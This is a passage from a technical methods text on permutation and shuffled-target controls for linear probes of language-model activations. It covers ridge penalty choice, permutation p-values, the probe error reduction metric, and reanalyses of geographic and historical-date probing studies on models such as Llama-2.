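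The new probe's two measures agree. Variance within countries is 4% of the total latitude variance, and a within-country correlation of 0.55 accounts for 30% of that 4%, or about 0.01 in R². An excess of only 0.01 in R² over a within-country shuffle can therefore correspond to a within-country correlation of 0.55, compared with about 0 for the shuffle. This makes the within-group correlation the best measure for comparing a probe with a within-group shuffle, both for probes on the full activations and for probes on activations without country information. Large countries dominate the pooled correlation because their places have the largest offsets, so it is worth repeating the calculation without Russia, Canada and the United States.

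For historical figures, even this measure shows little. The within-century correlation on Llama-2-7B was 0.12, and removing century information raised it only to 0.13. Half the probe's errors exceed 95 years, so it may be too imprecise to order people within a century. Longer periods or larger regions would make ordering easier, but they bring back the original ambiguity. For example, the latitude correlation within continents on Llama-2-7B was 0.80, while predicting the mean latitude of each place's true country gave 0.92.

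## Running and scoring the comparison

The researcher fits the probe to the control targets and compares its score with that of the probe fitted to the real targets. The steps are the same for a full permutation, a shuffle within countries or an exchange of whole centuries, and the first is to choose the ridge penalty λ.

### Keeping the penalty or tuning it again

The researcher has already used cross-validation to choose λ for the true coordinates. They can keep that value for the shuffled coordinates or repeat the cross-validation on every shuffle.

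Keeping the real probe's λ when fitting the control measures the real probe's capacity. The matrix that turns training targets into fitted values stays the same, so the control's training score shows how much arbitrary information that probe could store. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used ridge regression to predict people's brain responses to photographs from language-model embeddings of the captions. They refitted the regression to each of 1,000 shuffles of the responses, keeping the λ that had worked best on the correct responses, which saved computing time.

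Retuning for each shuffle tests the whole procedure, including the search for λ. In *Interpretable Machine Learning Predicts Parkinson's Disease Severity Using Motion-Corrected QSM MRI*, Andrade (2026) predicted the severity of motor symptoms in 28 people from brain scans and clinical data. Andrade shuffled the severity scores 200 times, and each time reran the entire cross-validation and reselected the model's settings.

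A retuned control is usually a weaker probe than the real one. No probe can beat the mean on random targets for unseen entities, so cross-validation tends to select the largest λ available, and how weak the control becomes depends on which values are searched. Barenholtz searched up to a λ of 100,000 for Gurnee and Tegmark's entities and up to 1,000 for some other data. In the earlier example where every squared singular value equals λ, a hundredfold increase in the penalty lowers the expected training score on random targets from 0.097 to 0.003. The lower score understates how much the real probe can memorise, because the real probe used the smaller penalty.

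On unseen entities, however, a negative control score inflates the excess, and retuning can reduce this by choosing a larger λ, which brings the score back towards 0. The real λ is therefore right for measuring capacity on training entities, while retuning is better for testing whether the complete procedure would find a map in unrelated data.

Retuning can also lower λ when the same entities occur in several contexts. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one activation of Lyon but keeps the others in the training set, so the error is smallest at the λ that best lets the probe memorize Lyon's random target.

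Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, trained linear probes on activations from three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted how a piece of evidence bears on a causal claim, for example whether it supports the claim or concerns a different question. For the main tests, Kong and Li fixed λ at 100 in advance. In a further test, they selected λ by cross-validation and repeated the selection inside every shuffle. Any choice that used the true labels should be made again with the shuffled ones, but a λ chosen without the labels can stay the same.

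Kong and Li's 144 training prompts came from 18 scenarios. They kept all prompts from a scenario in the same cross-validation fold and relabelled them together. The New York dataset needs similar grouping because holding out one university building while its neighbours stay in the training set makes prediction too easy. Leave-one-out tuning may therefore select a smaller λ than new complexes would require. Keeping each complex in one fold avoids this, but the researcher then has to fit the probe once for each fold.

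### Using one matrix for every shuffle

With a fixed λ, 1,000 shuffles need far less computing than 1,000 separate fits. Let *A* contain the training activations and *A*\* the test activations, both with the training means subtracted. If *y* is the list of training targets, the predictions for the test entities are

$$\hat{y}_{\text{test}} = Sy, \qquad S = M + A^*(A^TA+\lambda I)^{-1}A^T$$

Every entry of *M* is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training entities, so this term adds the mean training target. The matrix *S* depends on the activations and λ but not on the coordinates, so multiplying it by shuffled targets gives exactly the predictions of a probe refitted to those targets. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) gives the corresponding matrix for fitted values on the training items and also holds λ fixed across permutations.

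Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, applies the shortcut to probes meant to detect whether a language model saw benchmark questions during training. Braun arranges the matrix so that each question's prediction comes from a fit that excluded that question. For 2,000 questions, 24 layers, five folds and 1,000 shuffles, Braun estimates that the shuffling stage takes about 10¹¹ operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

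For the world places, with 31,668 training places and 4,096 features, computing $A^TA$ directly takes about 530 billion multiplications, but the shortcut requires this only once. Each shuffle of latitude and longitude then takes about 360 million, provided the researcher multiplies by $A^T$, the inverse and *A*\* in turn. Storing *S* itself would take about 250 million numbers and bring no benefit. The researcher can also process many shuffled latitudes together as columns of one target matrix.

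The same matrix works for within-group shuffles, group exchanges and random fields, since all of them change only the targets. Retuning λ for each shuffle takes more computation, but it doesn't require a new fit for each candidate value. The researcher computes a singular value decomposition of the activations once to get the principal directions. For each shuffle, the researcher then finds how much of the targets lies along each direction and reweights those amounts for every candidate λ. Logistic regression, lasso and neural networks have no such matrix, so they need a complete refit for each shuffle.

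A control task requires training a probe on the random targets. Training one probe on the true coordinates and scoring its predictions against shuffled test coordinates would save even more time, but it wouldn't test whether the probe can fit random targets. Suppose the probe's real R² is 0.88 and its predictions have 88% of the variance of the true coordinates, as well-calibrated predictions would. Its R² against shuffled coordinates would be about −0.88. A better probe would score even lower against them, whatever its capacity to memorise.

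Braun measured a related error in simulations with no real effect. Resampling the test items while keeping the fitted probe fixed produced false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of cases, at a threshold meant to allow 5%. Refitting the probe to permuted labels produced them in 2.0% to 2.5%. Resampling accounts for variation in the test items but not in the fitted weights.

### Repeating the choice of layer

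Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. The best of many scores is higher than a typical one even when none of the layers contains the information, so the control has to include the same search. If $R^2_\ell(y)$ is the score at layer ℓ for targets *y*, and $y^{(b)}$ are the targets after shuffle *b*, the comparison is between

$$T = \max_\ell R^2_\ell(y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad T^{(b)} = \max_\ell R^2_\ell(y^{(b)})$$

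For each shuffle, all layers must receive the same shuffled targets. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so separate shuffles would make their scores vary more independently than they really do. Braun states a rule of this kind for probe accuracy, but the final protocol avoids a search across layers by testing one weighted combination of layers fixed in advance. Kong and Li avoided the search more simply by choosing each model's second-to-last block before looking at the test data.

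The smallest Llama-2 model has 32 layers. If their control scores were independent, at least one layer would cross a 5% threshold in 81% of datasets with no real effect. Correlation between layers lowers that figure, but the size of the reduction can only be measured from the shuffles. Bavaresco and colleagues reported the most predictive layer for each small region of the brain, but they do not mention repeating that choice for each permutation when they describe their test.

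Choosing among kinds of model raises the same problem. Andrade compared four kinds for each of 13 sets of input variables, then ran the permutation test only for the best of the four. Repeating the choice in each shuffle could raise the p-values but not lower them. For the set with only clinical variables, the model scored at least as well on nine of the 200 shuffles as on the real data, giving a p-value of 0.0498. One more such shuffle would have raised the p-value to 0.055.

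The correction makes the significance test fair, but the best layer's score is still biased upward. To estimate accuracy without this bias, the researcher has to choose the layer on separate validation entities and report its score on entities not used to choose it.

### The p-value and the number of shuffles

For *B* shuffles, the permutation p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real data}}{1 + B}$$

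The 1 in the numerator stands for the real arrangement. If the coordinates had no relation to the activations, the real arrangement would be one of *B* + 1 random ones and would have the best score with probability 1/(*B* + 1). For errors in kilometres or years, "at least as well" means an error no larger than the real one.

With ten shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09. With 200, the minimum is 1/201, or about 0.005, which was the p-value for seven of Andrade's 13 models. With 1,000, it is about 0.001. Bavaresco and colleagues left out the added 1, so a response that beat all its shuffles would get a p-value of exactly 0. This makes little difference in a single test at the 5% level, but a p-value of 0 passes any correction for multiple tests.

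Running several tests on the same data requires more shuffles. A Bonferroni correction for 13 tests divides the 5% threshold by 13, so it requires a p-value below 0.0038, which 200 shuffles cannot produce. Testing 32 layers separately with this correction requires at least 639 shuffles. Using the maximum over layers requires fewer because it reduces the 32 tests to one.

With tens of thousands of entities in a dataset, a probe can get a small p-value even when it predicts poorly. For the 7,917 world places in a test set, the correlation between a control probe's predictions and its shuffled targets has a standard deviation of about 0.011. A correlation of 0.035 with the real targets would exceed those from about 999 of 1,000 shuffles but explain only 0.12% of the variance. Small datasets can also produce significant results of little use. Andrade's model with only clinical variables was significant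 at the 5% level with an R² of 0.023.

The size of the excess over the control scores is therefore more informative, and the researcher should report it with the average and spread of those scores. Zero is often the wrong reference value, because training scores are positive on random targets, and so are many scores for the best of several layers. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) compared all such measures with their average after shuffling. In one task, people read one answer by a human and one by GPT-5 and tried to pick the human one. The overlap between the features that guided their choices and the features that actually distinguished the answers was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not significantly higher than the average for shuffled features (p = 0.32).

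The excess also varies with the random split of entities into training and test sets. Kong and Li estimated confidence intervals by resampling complete pairs of related prompts. For places, the equivalent would be resampling whole complexes or countries. Resampling test predictions doesn't capture the variation in the fit, so the researcher should also repeat the analysis with several random splits.

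Any quantity subtracted from the score adds its own uncertainty. Braun corrected probe scores with a baseline estimated from a random split of reference questions. Across splits, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the permutation scores did. Accounting for this variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. An average over many shuffles is much more stable, but an average over ten still has almost a third of the standard deviation of a single shuffle.

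### Differences and ratios

Selectivity, as Hewitt and Liang defined it, is a difference between two scores. Liétard and colleagues used it for classification but introduced a ratio for regression, which they called probe error reduction (PER):

$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

A PER of 0 means that the real probe makes the same error as the control, and a PER of 1 means that it makes no error. When the error is the mean squared error and both tasks have the same target variance, PER is a function of the two R² values:

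$$\text{PER} = \frac{R^2_{\text{real}} - R^2_{\text{control}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{control}}}$$

If the control predicts the mean, its R² is 0 and PER equals the real R². If the control overfits and does worse than the mean, PER rises although the real predictions are no better. The table shows this for a real probe whose squared error is always half the target variance:

| Control error, as a multiple of the variance | Control R² | Difference in R² | PER |
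|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.15 | −0.15 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 5.54 | −4.54 | 5.04 | 0.91 |

Inflation is harder to notice in PER than in the difference, because PER can't exceed 1 while the difference can reach impossible values such as 5.04. An inflated PER of 0.91 looks like an excellent result.

If the targets are a linear function of Gaussian activations plus independent noise, and the probe is linear with no penalty, PER is the R² that the probe could reach with unlimited training data. This is because training on a limited number of entities multiplies the real and control errors by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. A probe with an R² of 0.50 and a PER of 0.57 could therefore reach an R² of 0.57 with unlimited data. With a penalty or a nonlinear probe, the factors generally differ, and PER no longer has this meaning.

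A simple remedy is to compare the real probe's error with the control's error or the error from always predicting the training mean, whichever is smaller. When the control uses a full permutation and is tested on unseen entities, this usually makes PER almost equal to R². The researcher should still report the control's error as a sign of overfitting.

PER is more useful with a within-group shuffle, because that control already scores high. In the example with four countries, a probe with the exact longitude scores 1.00 on the real longitudes and 0.96 after shuffling within countries. The difference is only 0.04, but PER is 1 because the real probe removes all the error that the control leaves. For one-hot country features, both the difference and PER are 0. With real activations, the within-group correlation is still the more direct measure of position within a country.

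### Kilometres, years and rank correlations

Errors in kilometres or years show whether a prediction would be useful in practice. For places, the error should be the distance along the surface of the globe. The median error describes a typical place, and the mean gives more weight to places that the probe puts on the wrong continent. Researchers should report either one beside the error from making the same prediction for every example, because an error of 2,000 kilometres would be poor for European cities but much better than this baseline for cities all over the world.

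A PER calculated from distances is not comparable with one calculated from squared errors. If the real probe halves every distance error, PER is 0.50 when calculated from distances but 0.75 when calculated from squared errors, because each squared error falls to a quarter.

Correlations between predictions and targets avoid the problem of negative control scores, because they stay near 0 on unseen entities however much noise the control probe fits. Passaro, Haim and Stella (2026), in *How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives*, reported both correlations and errors for models that predicted how creative readers found 1,029 short stories. They selected the models' settings on the real data, then kept those settings for a control with shuffled input features. In the control, the average rank correlation fell to −0.019, and the absolute error was larger than on the real data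 in all 70 comparisons.

Those 70 comparisons pair seven ways of describing a story with ten kinds of model, all applied to the same stories. They are not independent, so the p-value below 0.001 that Passaro and colleagues calculated from them probably overstates the evidence. Shuffling the ratings repeatedly and refitting all 70 combinations each time would account for this dependence.

A correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or an error of scale. If a probe dates everybody 500 years too late, its correlation with the true dates can still be 1. A rank correlation is also unaffected by the size of the gaps between dates. In a dataset where most people died after 1800, the rank correlation depends mainly on the order of recent figures, while R² depends heavily on whether the probe separates them from the few ancient ones. Reporting R², a rank correlation and an error in years shows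 these differences.

### Liétard and colleagues' city experiment

Liétard and colleagues applied a permuted-coordinate control to language models two years before Gurnee and Tegmark's study. They collected 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants, and 249 countries and territories, using the geographical centre of each country or territory as its location. They put each name into three sentences, "He lives in X", "She moved to X" and "I come from X", and averaged the activations of the last four layers over the tokens of the name.

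The models were GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which use the text on both sides of a word. For comparison, Liétard and colleagues included Word2Vec, a static embedding with one vector of 300 numbers per word. They trained two kinds of probe on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. One was lasso, a linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of the weights, and the other was a neural network with 100 hidden units. They set the lasso penalty by hand and did no further tuning. For the control, they permuted the targets ten times and averaged the errors.

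These are the mean errors for cities, in kilometres, with the resulting PER:

| Model | Lasso, real | Lasso, control | PER | Network, real | Network, control | PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 6,870 | 0.498 | 2,612 | 7,825 | 0.666 |
| BERT | 3,780 | 6,920 | 0.454 | 4,195 | 8,057 | 0.479 |
| BERT-large | 3,077 | 6,911 | 0.555 | 3,315 | 7,997 | 0.585 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 7,070 | 0.364 | 4,613 | 8,011 | 0.424 |
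| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 6,894 | 0.398 | 4,278 | 8,007 | 0.466 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 | 6,903 | 0.466 | 3,876 | 8,029 | 0.517 |

All the probes did much better on the real coordinates than on the permuted ones. Liétard and colleagues reported average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, and judged the predictions relatively accurate at the level of continents but not precise. They concluded that the models had learned limited geographic knowledge, that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa had learned more than smaller ones, and that contextual models were not significantly better than Word2Vec. Word2Vec had the smallest error in kilometres with the network and the second smallest with lasso, which supports the last conclusion.

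PER gives a misleading comparison between the two probes. For all five contextual models, the network makes larger errors than lasso on the real coordinates but has a higher PER, because its control error is also larger, at about 8,000 kilometres. Lasso's control error is close to 6,900 kilometres for nearly every model, which is probably about what a constant prediction would give. If 6,900 kilometres is used as the baseline for both probes, lasso comes out ahead for BERT, with a reduction of 0.45 compared with 0.39 for the network.

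Liétard and colleagues describe the split as random but do not specify whether all three sentences about a city stayed together. If they split the sentences individually, about 96% of test sentences would have had another sentence about the same city in the training set. The experiment would then have tested familiar cities in new contexts.

However, the control errors suggest that the sentences about each city stayed on the same side of the train-test split, or that Liétard and colleagues averaged them before training. If the network could have recognised a city from another sentence, it would have returned the city's permuted location at least some of the time, and its control error should have been lower than that of a constant prediction. Instead, its control error was about 1,100 kilometres higher than lasso's, and slightly higher than its own control error on Word2Vec, which has no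 sentence contexts.

### A high PER with poor predictions

Liétard and colleagues also trained the probes to predict population, and an inflated control error changed the models' ranking. For countries, they used five-fold cross-validation and measured the squared error in millions of people. With lasso, GPT-2 had the largest real error of the six models, 32,130, but also the highest PER, 0.372, because its control error was 51,171. Word2Vec had the smallest real error, 22,112, and the lowest PER, −0.242, because its control error was only 17,810. Liétard and colleagues noticed that GPT-2's high control error had produced an outlying PER.

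The problem affects more than GPT-2. A probe trained on permuted populations can't be expected to beat a constant prediction, so the variance of the country populations should be no more than about 17,810. All six lasso probes had larger errors than this on the true populations, so their R² was probably below 0, although five of them had a positive PER. Among the neural network probes, the one for BERT-large had both the highest PER, 0.630, and the largest error on the true populations, 17,166, which corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.04.

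PER also complicates their comparison between tasks. They concluded that a single number such as population is easier to learn than a location with two coordinates, but they calculated PER from distances for locations and from squared errors for populations. With the neural network, BERT's PER for cities was 0.479 for location and 0.694 for population. If every distance shrank in the same proportion, the location PER would be 0.73 when calculated from squared errors, slightly higher than the population score.

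Readers could find these problems only because Liétard and colleagues published the real and control errors as well as the ratios. Readers can also use the other figures to spot two control errors in the appendix that do not match the published PER values and appear to be misprints.

### What to report

A report on a shuffled-target test should state:

- the number of entities and of activations per entity, and whether the test uses new entities or only new contexts;
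- the unit of the shuffle, such as single places, places within a country or whole countries, and any entities that share a target;
- the number of features, the value of λ for the real and control probes, and their effective degrees of freedom;
- every choice of layer, penalty or model that used the true targets, and whether the researcher repeated it in each shuffle;
- the number of shuffles, with the average and spread of the control scores;
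- the real and control scores separately, for both training and test entities, before any difference or ratio;
- the error in kilometres or years, beside the error of a constant prediction.

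## What an excess over each control establishes

Each control destroys part of the relation between activations and targets and preserves the rest. If the real score exceeds the control score, the destroyed part was helping the probe. The excess supports a claim about that part alone, and any explanation that relies only on what the control preserved remains possible:

| Control | What an excess over it shows | What could still explain the excess |
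|---|---|---|
| Full permutation | The activations and the targets are statistically related | Membership of a country or century |
| Entity-specific random targets, tested in new contexts | The probe learns the real targets more easily than arbitrary ones | Membership of a country or century |
| Within-group shuffle | The activations contain information about order inside countries or centuries | Membership of smaller regions or shorter periods |
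| Group exchange | At that probe capacity, the arrangement of the groups matches geography or chronology | Features for continents or eras |
| Smooth random field | The activations fit latitude and longitude better than other patterns in which neighbours are similar | A field that is rougher than the real coordinates |

A probe can beat either the within-group shuffle or the exchange control without beating the other. Suppose a model has a separate feature for each country and one direction that encodes how far north a place is within its country. A probe on these activations beats the within-group shuffle, but it can fit a map with the countries exchanged as well as it fits the real one. If the model instead arranges country centres correctly along a few directions but does not encode positions within countries, a low-capacity probe beats the exchange control and ties with the within-group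 shuffle.

A tie is weaker evidence than an excess because it can mean either that the activations lack the structure or that the test could not detect it. The test can miss the structure when, for example, a probe has enough features to fit every exchanged map.

### Selectivity as an amount of information

Pimentel and colleagues had rejected the distinction between finding information in a representation and learning the task. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended it with a short calculation. It applies to probes that assign a probability to every possible label. The loss of such a probe is its cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. For a label *T* and a representation *R*, the loss is

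$$L_{\text{real}} = H(T) - I(T;R) + D_{\text{real}}$$

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label without the representation, and the mutual information *I*(*T*;*R*) is how much the representation reduces it. *D* is the extra loss from the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A low loss can therefore have either of Hewitt and Liang's two explanations for a good score: the representation is informative, which makes *I* large, or the probe has learned the task well, which makes *D* small.

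Random labels that are independent of the representation have no mutual information with it. If they also occur with the same frequencies as the real labels, subtracting one loss from the other gives

$$L_{\text{control}} - L_{\text{real}} = I(T;R) + D_{\text{control}} - D_{\text{real}}$$

Selectivity measured this way equals the mutual information plus an error, which is zero when the probe fits both tasks equally well. Nobody can compute either *D*, because that would require knowing the true probabilities.

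The assumption of independence is appropriate when the test entities do not appear in training. When the same places occur in both training and test, a probe can also learn the control task, so the difference understates *I*.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared control tasks with Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which keeps the labels and randomises the representations. In theory the two methods differ only by terms that don't depend on the probe. To test this, they trained part-of-speech probes on a multilingual version of BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked the probes by each method. They report that the rankings agree closely, but the rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16. They judged these against the correlation between accuracy and cross-entropy under a single method, which was just as low, at 0.06 to 0.18, so the algebra supports the equivalence better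 than the experiment does.

The same subtraction works for coordinates. Suppose the probe's prediction is a normal distribution around the predicted value, with a variance equal to the probe's mean squared error. The difference in loss, in bits, is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\text{control error}}{\text{real error}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\text{PER})$$

where PER is probe error reduction calculated from squared errors. If the control predicts the mean, a real R² of 0.88 corresponds to 1.5 bits for each coordinate. An overfitted control with an R² of −0.15 would add 0.1 bits, and one with an R² of −4.54 would add 1.2. These additions belong to $D_{\text{control}}$ and reveal nothing about the activations.

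A place's true country gives about 2.3 bits of information on its latitude, because a prediction from the country's mean latitude alone has an R² of 0.96. Mutual information counts all bits equally, whether they come from a map, a country label or the spelling of a name, and whether or not the language model did anything to produce them.

### Where the information came from

A probe will show an excess over a shuffled-target control on any representation that is related to the coordinates, because shuffling breaks the coordinates' link to everything at once, including the activations, the names, the words in the names and the inputs to the network's first layer. The excess therefore can't show that the network computed the coordinates or that training produced them, although people often conclude both.

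Testing these conclusions requires a control representation, a different set of vectors for the same entities. The researcher keeps the real coordinates and replaces the activations with vectors from a source that lacks the supposed cause. A test of whether the network's layers computed the coordinates should use vectors from before those layers or from a method that has no layers. A test of whether training produced the coordinates should use activations from an untrained copy of the network.

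The shuffled-target control is still necessary because the representations may differ in size. For the world places, an unpenalised probe reproduces about 1% of the variance of random training targets when it uses 300 numbers per name, and 13% when it uses 4,096. The comparison should also use the same entities and the same split for each representation.

### Static embeddings and the claim that the model computed the coordinates

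Static embeddings such as Word2Vec give every word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it in text. They did about as well as contextual models in Liétard and colleagues' city experiment. Barenholtz represented each name in Gurnee and Tegmark's data by the average of its words' vectors, using standard 300-dimensional GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText embeddings. Ridge probes on these averages had an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for world places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Their R² would exceed that of a full permutation by about 0.5, although no network had processed the names.

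To find out how static vectors could encode coordinates, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names varied with longitude. Names of eastern places tended to be closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and names of western places to words associated with American universities. For some individual words, this similarity correlated with a coordinate at up to 0.45.

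Averaged words can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles it shares links with. These entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures. The following results cover only those items:

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
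|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For year of death, the entity vectors and Llama-2-7B are statistically indistinguishable in R². For places, Llama-2-7B's R² is higher by 0.11 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.24). The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B in R² for places, but their median error in kilometres is about twice as large. The number of features explains little of Llama-2-7B's lead. When Barenholtz reduced the model's activations to 300 principal components, its R² on a slightly larger set of places fell only from 0.88 to between 0.86 and 0.87.

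Despite these comparisons, processing a name in context through the language model's layers clearly makes its coordinates much easier to decode. Before the first layer, the vector for a name's last token gave an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude. Averaging the input vectors of all the tokens raised these only to 0.53 and 0.60, whereas layer 24 gave 0.88 for both. The layers may help by identifying which place a name refers to and retrieving what the model has learned about it, since the entity vectors reach most of the same R² once someone supplies the place's identity.

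Barenholtz also tested how much decodable information static word vectors share with model activations. He fitted a linear map from the static vectors to the activations, subtracted its predictions from the activations and trained new probes on the remainder. Llama-2-7B's R² for places fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the coordinate and the static vectors used. When he assigned the static vectors to the wrong names before fitting the map, the subtraction left the score almost unchanged, so the drop depends on the match between names and vectors. However, the country can be decoded from both representations, so the drop is not evidence that they share anything more specific about location.

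The entity vectors have two advantages over a language model. Each vector is assigned to a known entity, whereas the model has to infer the entity from its name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the datasets. But Wikipedia2Vec learned from far less text than Llama-2 did. Barenholtz calls the vectors an existence proof, and his results do show that fixed associations can carry most of the decodable signal. It is unclear whether richer associations could also match Llama-2-7B's median error of 758 kilometres.

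### Untrained networks and the claim that training produced the coordinates

Static embeddings are themselves trained, so they can't show what a network does without training. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, made the relevant comparison in a small, artificial world. They studied a transformer that other researchers had trained on random walks through Manhattan. Each training sequence contains an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "N" or "SW", and the network learns to predict the next move. It never receives latitudes or longitudes.

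Beckmann and colleagues averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection to get one vector of 1,600 numbers for each. They trained a ridge probe on 80% of the intersections and tested it on the rest. At layer 6, the R² was 0.988 for both coordinates. On a copy of the network with random weights, it was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude.

The untrained copy probably scores so high because of the data. In training rides, the destination is typically nine moves from the origin, so rides through an intersection tend to start and end near it. A network with random weights still mixes the origin and destination vectors into later activations, so averaging those activations over many rides gives neighbouring intersections similar vectors.

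A full permutation of the targets would hide this completely, because a probe on the untrained copy would beat that control by about half the variance. Beckmann and colleagues did shuffle the targets in another test, in which a probe identified the current intersection. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.03%, close to chance for about 4,500 intersections. This rules out a probe that can reach such accuracy on arbitrary targets, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy an untrained network would provide. In the coordinate test, the comparison with the untrained copy shows that training removed about 97% of the squared error left by a probe on that copy.

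Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, avoided the problem by inventing a city. They scattered 1,024 places with arbitrary identifiers over a grid 100 kilometres wide, then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences that state the distance and direction between pairs of places. They tested a nonlinear probe on places left out of the probe's training set. Before the language model was trained on the sentences, the probe's R² was −0.01 for one coordinate and −0.10 for the other, and its average error was 39.2 kilometres. Predicting the centre of the city for every place would give an error of about 38 kilometres. After the training, R² was 1.00 for both coordinates and the average error was 1.2 kilometres.

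In this experiment, training clearly produced the decodable coordinates, because the names contained no information about them. But Garg's spelling baselines predict a good deal of geography from the letters of real place names alone, and an untrained network would preserve some of that information. The result for an invented city therefore can't replace an untrained control on real names.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also compare models before and after training in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. They tuned three language models with 9 to 20 billion parameters to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings. Probes for latitude and longitude made smaller errors on every tuned model than on the same model before tuning. During tuning, however, the models received each description together with its location,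 in some versions as written coordinates. The comparison therefore shows what this tuning added, but not how a language model learns geography from ordinary text.

### Held-out countries and held-out continents

Calling the decoded coordinates a map is an even stronger claim. If a model represents all places in one coordinate system, a probe that learns to convert it to latitude and longitude in some regions should also work in others. A block holdout tests this by leaving a whole region or period out of the probe's training data. Gurnee and Tegmark reported some success when holding out countries, while Barenholtz reported failure when holding out continents. However, the two tests used different metrics and block sizes.

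Gurnee and Tegmark left out one block at a time and measured the proximity error, the share of all entities whose predicted locations lie closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction does. A perfect prediction scores 0, and random predictions average 0.5. The following are averages over blocks for Llama-2-70b:

| Dataset | Block | Block included in training | Block held out |
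|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probes placed held-out countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees.

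Barenholtz held out five continents in turn and pooled the predictions. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both under random splits. All the other representations had negative scores too. Model size doesn't explain the difference between the studies, since Gurnee and Tegmark found almost the same proximity error for held-out countries with Llama-2-7B (0.170) as with the largest model.

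Proximity error can be low even when predictions are far from the true locations. If predictions covered the globe evenly, an error of about 5,300 kilometres would give a proximity error of 0.164. Real places cluster, so the true errors are probably smaller, but a probe can shift a whole country into an empty stretch of ocean and still get a low proximity error. R² penalises the same shift in proportion to the square of its distance.

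Chance is also an easy standard for held-out countries, because their neighbours remain in the training set. Suppose a probe could identify only a place's continent and scattered its predictions at random within it. For any target, about half of that continent's places would have predictions closer to the true location than the target's own. By Barenholtz's counts, Europe and the Americas each contain about 30% of the places, Asia 22%, Oceania 11% and Africa 7%. The proximity error would then range from about 0.04 in Africa to 0.15 in Europe and the Americas, or a little more near the boundaries between continents. The observed 0.164 is far below the chance value of 0.5, but no better than a probe could achieve from continent membership alone. Comparing the result with maps that swap countries within their continents, as in the group exchange, would remove this advantage.

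The negative R² for held-out continents should also be compared with a reference value below 0. Predicting the overall mean gives an R² of 0, but the probe's training data excludes the held-out continent, so always predicting the training mean gives a lower score. Based on approximate mean coordinates for each continent, that score would be a pooled R² of about −0.3 for latitude and −0.7 for longitude. Llama-2-7B's scores are close to these values, so the probe did little better than always predicting the training mean.

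A linear probe could fail this test for longitude even if the activations contained each place's exact position in three dimensions. If it were trained on places spread evenly along the equator between 0° and 180° east, it would predict about 90° east for a place at 90° west, an error of half the circumference. When Barenholtz held out the Americas, Llama-2-7B's median error in longitude was 152.5°. Latitude doesn't wrap around the globe as longitude does, so the poor result for latitude is better evidence that the probe did not find a direction that works worldwide. Such a direction may still exist in the activations, since a probe trained on four continents can favour regional features that happen to vary with latitude there.

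Probes transfer better for dates than for coordinates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five consecutive blocks of nearly equal size. If differences between blocks account for about 80% of the variance, predicting the training mean gives a pooled R² of about −0.45. Llama-2-7B scored 0.19, Pythia-2.8B 0.11 and GloVe −0.11, so all three transferred to some extent to the held-out period. Llama-2-7B's median error was 97 to 133 years for the three middle blocks, close to the 101 years under random splits, but 509 years for the earliest block and 337 for the latest. The probe could therefore interpolate between periods it had seen but was much worse at extrapolating beyond them. This agrees with the small loss that Gurnee and Tegmark found for held-out centuries, nearly all of which have neighbours on both sides.

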